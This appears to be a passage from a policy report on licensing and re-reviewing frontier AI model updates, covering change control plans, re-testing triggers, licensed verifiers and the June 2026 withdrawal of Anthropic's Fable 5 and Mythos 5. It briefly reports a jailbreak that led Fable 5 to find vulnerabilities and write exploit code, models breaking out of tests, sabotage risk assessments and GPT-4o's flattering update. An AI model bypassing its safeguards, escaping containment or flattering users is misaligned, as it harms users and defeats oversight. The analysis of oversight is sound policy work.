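A company can avoid almost any threshold if the regulator considers each change alone. With the European threshold at 10²⁵ operations, an outside firm could stay below it on each of four changes of 4 × 10²⁴, though together they would total 1.6 × 10²⁵. Several firms could do the same in turn, each modifying the previous firm's version. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add the changes together and establish which models descended from which.

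The American threshold is harder to avoid in this way because it counts later training as well as the original run. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then made three further runs of 4 × 10²⁴, the total would be

9 × 10²⁵ + 3 × (4 × 10²⁴) = 1.02 × 10²⁶.

The third run would make it a frontier model. But once a model is over the threshold, the regulator cannot tell from the added operations which later update needs attention.

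Companies can also split a deployment change into small steps. Suppose a provider first lets a model read a customer's files, then lets it edit them, and later lets it run for hours without supervision. Each step may look modest, but the final service can cause harm that the first could not. A capability rule would have the same problem if it let each update raise the model's score on a hacking test by three points without review, because five updates could raise the score by 15 points. A fixed maximum score would prevent this if the company ran the test on every update.

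The risk test is harder to evade by splitting a large change into small updates if the developer must keep checking whether its original reasons for calling the model safe still hold. This advantage is lost if the developer writes a new justification after every update and compares the next version only with that. The FAA must consider earlier design changes when it decides whether a new one is significant. An AI regulator could adopt this rule by comparing each update with the last version that passed a full review, not just with the previous version. The developer would have to keep the reviewed version so that testers could run new tests on both it and the update.

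## Approving changes in advance and renewing approval over time

A regulator can avoid reviewing every update separately by agreeing beforehand on which changes a company may make. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for fractures in X-rays. It calls the agreement a predetermined change control plan.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

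A device manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which the manufacturer may want to retrain whenever more data comes in. The FDA had already accepted some plans for future changes before Congress explicitly authorized it to do so in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The act added section 515C to the main federal law on medical devices.

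The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that it contain three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that detects broken wrists. In its description of planned changes, the company might say that it will retrain the software on images from two more brands of X-ray machine. The protocol would explain where the images come from and how the company keeps test images out of the training data. It would also set acceptance criteria, such as the new version finding at least 95% of fractures. The impact assessment would cover risks such as the software getting worse on images from the older machines. The FDA also expects manufacturers to consider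 how planned changes affect one another, something OpenAI failed to do adequately when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

The plan has to be narrow. In its 2024 draft guidance for all devices, the FDA says a plan should include "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify (quoted by the law firm King & Spalding). Fixes for safety problems, new groups of patients and most changes that need new clinical data generally don't belong in a plan, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. The device must also keep its intended use. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), explains that the manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly once the FDA authorises it. A change that isn't in the plan or can't meet its acceptance criteria needs a new submission.

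Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was one of the first devices with such a plan. The software shows a person doing a heart ultrasound how to move the probe to get a usable picture. In a trial, eight nurses with no experience of ultrasound used it to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists judged almost 99% of the scans good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The manufacturer can test a retrained version in the same way. Most AI devices on the US market have no such plan.

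Section 515C also limits gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they may compare the new device only with the version the FDA cleared or approved before any changes were made under the plan.

### The European rule

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar exemption. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after it goes on sale, however, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial when the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

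The important difference from the American plan is that the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, so no regulator approves the list of changes beforehand. A provider could describe the expected changes loosely and learn only in a later investigation that the authorities disagreed. Like the other rules on high-risk systems, the exemption does not apply to general-purpose models as such.

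### A plan for a general-purpose chatbot

A plan for a hosted chatbot might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the provider and the regulator agree |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Post-training to improve programming and reduce needless refusals; edits to the system prompt; replacement of filters |
| Changes that need a new application | A new pre-trained model; tools that act on outside computer systems; publication of the weights |
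| Tests | 4,900 harmful requests to each version; hacking and biology tests with a large token budget; tests for flattery and deception |
| Limits | Harmful answers at most half a percentage point more common than in the last version the regulator fully reviewed; hacking score below a fixed ceiling |
| Release | 1% of users for a week, then everyone |
| Rollback | The provider keeps the previous version ready and restores it within 24 hours if the new one breaks a limit |
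| Expiry | After six months, or when someone finds a new dangerous capability |

The figure of 4,900 comes from the earlier calculation for rare failures and assumes that both versions give harmful answers 1% of the time. The 24 hours is about how long OpenAI took to restore the old GPT-4o after deciding to.

This plan is weaker than one for a medical device, first because its list of permitted changes describes them less completely. For a device, "retrain on images from two more machines" describes the change fairly completely, because the software will still do only one job. But "post-training to improve programming" describes only what the developer hopes to achieve, and the same training will also alter the chatbot's answers about medicine, politics and everything else in ways the provider can't predict.

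The tests have a similar problem. Cardiologists who check whether a scan is usable are testing nearly everything that Caption Guidance is for. But the chatbot's plan includes a test for flattery only because of the GPT-4o update, and a plan written in 2024 would probably have allowed that update. Releasing updates in stages would help less than it seems to, since people in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version, and a release to just 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time would have reached five million people.

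The hacking ceiling is reliable only to the extent that testers can draw out what the model can do. Mythos Preview could have passed a test of known cryptographic attacks in April 2026 and still found the HAWK attack by June. Caption Guidance does not raise this problem, because a nurse using it cannot discover an unrelated ability such as breaking digital signatures.

A plan like this would still be useful for replacing filters, which the provider can test separately from the model, and for updating a narrow product such as a hospital's dosing assistant. For post-training the chatbot itself, the regulator would be approving a testing procedure more than a set of changes.

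Anthropic has tried a different way to cover later models. In a 2025 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful autonomous actions by the model. It said the same assessment applied to future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Under this approach, a new model is exempt from a new assessment if the old argument still holds for it, however the developer produced it. This avoids the need for a list of permitted training changes, but somebody has to check that each new model is within the scope.

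### Fixed terms and re-testing triggers

A change plan does not cover new discoveries about an unchanged model. A regulator could address these with a lifecycle licence, which remains valid only while the holder meets conditions on testing, reporting, changes and renewal.

The simplest form of renewal is a licence that expires on a fixed date. Renewed reactor licences last 20 years, but an AI model's licence term would have to be months, and some models, like Gemini 3.7 Flash, would not last even that long. Renewal therefore makes more sense for a licence that covers the developer. The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has a very light form of this. A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, renewed each year. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so renewing it would not test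 safety.

Other licences could require new tests after a set time, a set increase in computing power or a gain in capability. Developers have used all of these triggers in their own safety frameworks. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to re-test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective computing power counts an improvement in training methods as if the developer had used more computing power. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better methods for drawing out a model's capabilities.

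OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgement. It called for a model to be reviewed again when a change in deployment, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant features, made the existing safety report inapplicable. The FRONTIER bill's definition of a substantial modification includes nearly the same three examples. OpenAI's framework also covered updates that proved unexpectedly capable, which the bill's definition does not mention.

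The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a trigger based on the speed of progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The trigger is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's contribution is plausibly the reason.

### What faster progress does to the triggers

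In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside examination of that pace. METR reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing over 11 weeks, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

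The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, as Lorica notes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it.

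If the estimate is right, six months between re-tests now allows as much progress on these tasks as a year did before. Even without the acceleration, six months would have been too long for Mythos Preview, because its first re-test would have come in October, about four months after Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack.

A trigger based on raw computing power would hardly register the change, because the acceleration came mostly from elsewhere. Effective computing power does better. Suppose a company's effective computing power used to grow tenfold a year. A fourfold trigger would then require new tests after

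log 4 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.60 years,

or a little over seven months. At double the pace, it would require them after about three and a half months. But the company has to work out its effective computing power from benchmark results and internal experiments, which a regulator would find much harder to check than electricity use or a count of chips.

Capability triggers also depend on judgement, and people can disagree about whether a company has passed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had passed its threshold for accelerated progress. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing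 that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

A regulator should combine the triggers. A time limit is easy to enforce and covers models that nobody has updated, and a capability trigger can bring the next test forward when progress is fast.

### Safety arguments that change with the evidence

A company could also continuously review its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes software that would help developers revise a safety case as the evidence changes. The idea comes from the makers of self-driving cars.

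The system records which evidence supports which claim in a form that a computer can check, so a developer can see which parts of the argument a change affects. It also attaches measurable indicators to the claims and sets a limit for each indicator. When an indicator passes its limit, the system warns that the claim may no longer hold.

Cârlan and colleagues applied this to a template safety case about hacking. Suppose such a case claims that a model cannot help an unskilled person break into a company network, based on a low score on simulated attacks. If a new scaffold raises the score past the limit, the system would mark that claim and any broader claim that depends on it as unsupported. The developer would then have to add a safeguard, restrict the model or find another argument. Reactor licence holders do something similar when they work out which accident analyses depend on a pump.

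Live data could provide other indicators, such as the share of blocked requests that concern malware or the number of accounts suspended each week. These figures are hard to interpret, because a fall in blocked requests might mean that there are fewer attackers or that attackers have found a way around the filter.

Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the original argument has to be right. An indicator can only reveal a danger that somebody thought to measure. If a safety case had no claim about cryptography, the HAWK attack would not have changed any of its indicators. The proposal is more useful for keeping a good argument up to date than for finding what it left out, so a regulator that accepted such cases would still want outsiders to look for missing claims.

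### Licensed verifiers with continuing access

The FRONTIER Act would give that job to IVOs, the private assessors it would license. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance who helped develop the idea, argued in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the government should license private verifiers because nobody yet has adequate tests for frontier models. A market for verification would attract money and talent to work on them. Small groups such as METR now depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

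Under the July text, an organisation that wants a licence must send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan. The plan must set out its tests and measures, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, how it will keep its methods up to date, and whom it will employ. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

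The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs materially from its plan or relies on methods that new technology has made obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if the controls on catastrophic risk in a model it verified turn out to be unacceptable. It can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Fathom, an organisation that promotes the use of IVOs, praises the bill for letting verifiers compete and improve their methods instead of writing one method into law.

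The IVO gets continuing access to a very large developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer can impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO must describe any significant limit on its access in its report. METR had less access at Anthropic, where it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

The IVO chooses how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. It sends each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether that is enough.

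If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, so they do not limit how long it takes to analyse a worrying result. Separately, the developer must report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

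These steps would take time. The licensing rules would be due within 180 days. A very large developer would then have to hire an IVO within a year of the first one with spare capacity being licensed. Trahan's later revision may change these details, but according to Hashim and colleagues, it still relies on IVOs.

### How many review teams a regulator would need

Suppose each of five frontier developers submits an update every six weeks, and the regulator wants to review all of them. The number of reviews in a year is

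5 × (52 ÷ 6) ≈ 43.

If each review occupies one team for eight weeks, the number of teams needed is

43.3 × 8 ÷ 52 ≈ 6.7,

or seven teams working all year without a break. If all five developers submitted on the same day, the regulator would need ten teams for two weeks out of every six, because the old reviews would overlap with the new ones.

It would be possible to staff seven teams. With five people on each, the regulator would need 35 specialists, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it regulates. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which dealt mainly with one question, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. A team of five working for eight weeks would have 40 person-weeks to cover hacking, biology, deception and everything else.

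Hiring more teams would not fix the delay. If a developer submits an update every six weeks and waits eight weeks for an answer, its next update will be ready before the regulator has decided on the last one. The regulator could finish sooner by putting more people on each review, but some work, such as checking a new cryptographic attack, is hard to shorten.

Faster progress makes this worse in one of two ways. If developers submitted updates every three weeks, there would be about 87 reviews a year and the regulator would need 14 teams. If they kept to six weeks, each update would contain roughly twice as much change, and last year's results would be a poorer guide to its effects. Either is possible, because METR measured the pace of improvement at one company, not the frequency of releases. The growth limits in the SAFE AI Act would ease the problem by slowing developers instead of speeding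 up the regulator.

Advance approval helps more than extra staff would. If four updates in five fell within an agreed plan, only about nine a year would need a full review. Two teams could handle those, leaving the other five teams to check whether companies were following their plans. But this is worthwhile only if the plans exclude the dangerous updates, which a plan for a general-purpose model cannot guarantee.

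A law could also set a deadline for the regulator. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compulsory federal evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that developers could release a model if the evaluators did not finish in time. If reviews took eight weeks and the deadline were six, companies could release every update before its evaluation was finished. A regulator that is short of staff should instead examine fewer updates properly, choosing some by risk and some at random.

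### Urgent safety fixes

Any rule that delays updates can also delay fixes. If a company finds that its chatbot is encouraging users to harm themselves, eight weeks is too long to wait for permission to fix it. The FDA's model would not provide quick approval either, because safety fixes generally fall outside a change plan.

Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), the holder of a reactor licence may depart from its conditions in an emergency if doing so is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly be enough. The holder must tell the NRC within an hour. An AI licence could similarly let a company act first in an emergency and report afterwards.

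The emergency exception should depend on the kind of fix. Restoring a version that the regulator has already reviewed, switching off a tool or blocking more requests will rarely create a serious new danger, so a company should be able to make these changes immediately. Retraining is riskier, so a company could switch off the affected feature first and run the agreed tests before releasing a retrained model. The company would also have to show afterwards that the emergency was real, because otherwise companies would soon label ordinary updates as safety fixes.

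### Assessors who depend on the companies

An IVO's income would come from the companies it assesses. Very few companies would be large enough for the FRONTIER Act to require them to hire one, so an IVO might have only one or two clients. Losing one could put it out of business, which would give it a strong reason to avoid upsetting them.

The bill provides some protection by requiring rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing an IVO's funding sources. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether IVOs were independent and had enough capacity. The threat of losing its licence should discourage an IVO from overlooking problems, though it might also encourage the IVO to list every conceivable weakness to avoid being accused of missing something.

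The bill bars large developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result of the yearly audit, but leaves the equivalent safeguard for IVOs to later regulations. A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. This immunity might persuade more organisations to enter a risky business, but it removes much of the financial penalty for careless work.

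METR's record shows that an assessor can criticise a company that controls its access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its later assessment of accelerating research, though it used free tokens from the company. An IVO that needed the company's fees to pay its staff would find it harder to make such criticisms.

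The regulator could instead collect the fees and assign an IVO to each developer, perhaps for a fixed term. The developer would still pay for the assessment but could not choose its assessor or dismiss one for a critical report.

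## Restricting or withdrawing a model after release

An assessor who finds a danger in a released model can only report it. A regulator with legal authority then has to restrict the model. The regulator also needs a way to learn about problems from the developer or outsiders, and a way to reach every copy of the model, or at least every company that offers it. It needs a rule for lifting the restriction too, so that the company knows what standard to meet. Airworthiness directives give the FAA most of this for aircraft. When the US government made an AI company withdraw two models in June 2026, it had the legal authority but very little of the rest.

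### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking skill to decide which models qualified. According to the order, nothing in the section on this framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

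This disclaimer applies only to its own section, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who do defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, or face criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement also covered "deemed exports", which are transfers of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality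 in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone.

Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the department privately informs one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also calls the step unprecedented. Accounts of the legal basis differ. Bloomberg's report mentions laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, while Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* cites a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies. That act exempts most decisions made under it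 from the usual administrative procedure law, including its rules on judicial review, so a company has few quick ways to contest such a letter.

The government had acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the order removed one product while leaving the same abilities available elsewhere, because one of the other models was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights.

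Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of their "diversion risks", the risks of the models reaching people who should not have them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms soon afterwards. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for about three of the 22 days after its release.

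The main technical change in the meantime was a new filter. According to Anthropic, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government could have set a pass mark for such a filter at the start, but it never published one.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview began on 26 June with around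 20 companies.

OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the company also objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a general release after further technical tests and talks, and OpenAI went ahead on 9 July.

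The framework for such previews did not exist yet, since the agencies had until the start of August to design it. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but chose not to publish it, so customers and foreign governments cannot check what a model has to do to pass.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but says the government now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when the public can use a model, all without explicit authority from Congress. After what happened to Anthropic, any company that receives a "voluntary" request has a strong reason to agree.

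The administration can point to the executive order, which makes the framework voluntary and states that it is not a licensing scheme. According to Fortune, OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

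The Center is plainly right about Anthropic, which needed an actual licence for 18 days. The evidence is less direct for OpenAI, because the published accounts mention no explicit threat, though having to wait for White House clearance before a launch is much like needing approval. Neither case looks much like reactor licensing, which gives the licence holder a licensing basis for judging later changes. OpenAI got permission to launch GPT-5.6 but no public rule about which updates would need permission again. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, outsiders could not tell whether it needed clearance.

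*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), a House letter of 18 June, said the action raised important questions for the wider AI industry. In August five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter with nine questions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked about the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, the officials responsible, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a technique that gets around a model's safeguards) from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

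Another question concerns changes to a model that officials demand informally by threatening export controls. For reactors, the NRC's backfit rule addresses this problem by requiring the agency to justify most changes it imposes. AI developers currently have no such protection, and the public may never learn that officials asked for a change.

### Emergency orders in the bills before Congress

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a more formal power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

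The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to rescind the order once the developer met those conditions or the risk had passed.

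The developer could demand a quick administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of each order. A developer that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

The Fable episode would have ended before a single provisional order expired, so Anthropic might never have received a full written finding, though it would at least have known what to fix. But the Secretary would have had trouble justifying any order. For help with a cyber weapon, the bill counts only assistance that is "not otherwise publicly available". If older public models could do everything described in Amazon's report, Fable 5 would not have met that test.

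The bill might still not prevent another letter like the one in June. It would make emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Department could argue that an export control concerns the risk of diversion instead, and skip the bill's hearing and deadlines.

The bill's list of critical safety incidents also omits jailbreaks that have harmed nobody, though it includes stolen weights, loss of control and harm that has already happened. A large developer would have to report such a jailbreak only if it amounted to a catastrophic risk. In June the government learned of the problem from another company's researchers. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on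 how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

A scale like this could help officials decide when to act, but a technique can score low on one measure and high on another. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique added almost nothing to what other models could do, yet it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, which anyone could try. The companies that would receive the orders should not be the only ones deciding how to weigh a low score against a high one.

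The Center for American Progress treats the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act is the House bill on shutting down risky models that Baeza Garcia reported in July. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had not decided how much power the government would have.

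### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has legal power to act on general-purpose AI models after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine.

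The first serious use of these powers may concern the models that broke out of tests in summer 2026. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could take a model off the European market but could not regulate the tests in which the break-ins happened.

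### One order applied to three forms of release

Suppose a regulator learns of a prompt that makes a model write working attacks on hospital networks. It orders the developer to stop offering the model within 24 hours. The order ends when the developer has added a filter and an independent tester has made 1,000 varied attempts to get past it, with no more than four successes. If the true success rate were 1%, a result that good would occur only about 3% of the time, so the regulator could be fairly confident that the rate was lower. The effect of this order depends on who holds the weights:

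| Step | Hosted by the developer | Hosted by several cloud companies | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop access | The developer switches the model off | Each company switches it off | Public sites remove the files, but private copies keep running |
| Notify users | The developer writes to account holders | Each company writes to its own customers | The regulator can only publish a warning |
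| Check compliance | The regulator sends test requests and inspects the logs | The regulator repeats this at each company | The regulator can check businesses but not private computers |
| Install the filter | The developer installs it once | Every company has to install the same version | Users can leave it out |
| Lift the order | Service resumes for everyone | Companies may resume on different days | Businesses can offer the model again; private users never stopped |

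A hosted model is easy to restrict or withdraw, as OpenAI's one-day rollback of GPT-4o suggests, provided the order uses categories the developer can recognise. A provider can cut off an account, a feature or a version, and can block most users in a given country. It usually doesn't know users' citizenship, so the June letter, which nominally restricted foreigners, also cut off every American.

When several cloud companies host a model, the regulator has to decide who receives an order to restrict or withdraw it. In June the order went to Anthropic, which asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC. Sending the order only to the developer means relying on its contracts and cooperation. An order that also named the hosts would be safer, though a data centre abroad might fall under another government's law.

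Once a model's weights have been downloaded, an attacker may already have a copy. The regulator would do better to warn hospitals immediately about the weaknesses the model exploits, even though the warning might also help attackers. The filter test in the order would have been far more useful before release.

### What withdrawal costs users

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had deployed the withdrawn product to hundreds of millions of people. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Axios reported that losing the two models had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. An order meant to hinder attackers can therefore hinder defenders more if the attackers have another model and the defenders relied on the withdrawn one.

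The senators' letter is mostly about the longer-term effects. Customers who think the government may switch off an American model without notice may choose a Chinese one, perhaps with open weights that nobody can withdraw. The senators mention that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but customers do have this incentive.

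The government withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, before many businesses could depend on it. Withdrawing a model after a year would be much more disruptive. A hospital might have to move its dosing assistant to another model overnight, without having tested the assistant's doses on that model. Regulators can't always act early, because people often discover dangerous capabilities late. Regulators could require important users to keep a tested fallback, and give them a few days to switch when the danger allows. The A320 directive similarly allowed flights to a repair site.

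The regulator could also exempt some users, as Lutnick did on 26 June. This keeps essential services running, but officials then choose who may use the most capable models.

### Using the power for political ends

The Center for American Progress describes three hypothetical cases. In the first, an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. In the second, it holds back one company's model while approving a rival's. In the third, it demands changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

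The suspicion has some basis, because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. It had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that officials were singling it out. The GPT-5.6 preview weakens the suspicion a little, since OpenAI had to delay its launch despite having signed a contract with the Defense Department. But the government made only a request to OpenAI, whereas it threatened Anthropic with prosecution. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it treated the companies differently because of their models or because of politics.

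Publishing the details of a jailbreak would help people use it. That is a good reason for the administration to withhold the prompt for a while, but not the standard or the conditions for lifting an order. The senators offered to accept a classified annex for sensitive material. The Center wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule a restriction, whichever law the government uses.

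The FRONTIER Act's deadlines and hearing would provide some of these protections, but they would leave the first decision to one political appointee. A technical finding from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would be a useful additional check. Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the withdrawal. The law could require CAISI to try the reported technique on comparable models within a few days of any emergency order, and to publish whether they behaved the same way as the restricted model. In June, this would have quickly shown whether Fable 5 posed a danger that comparable models did not.
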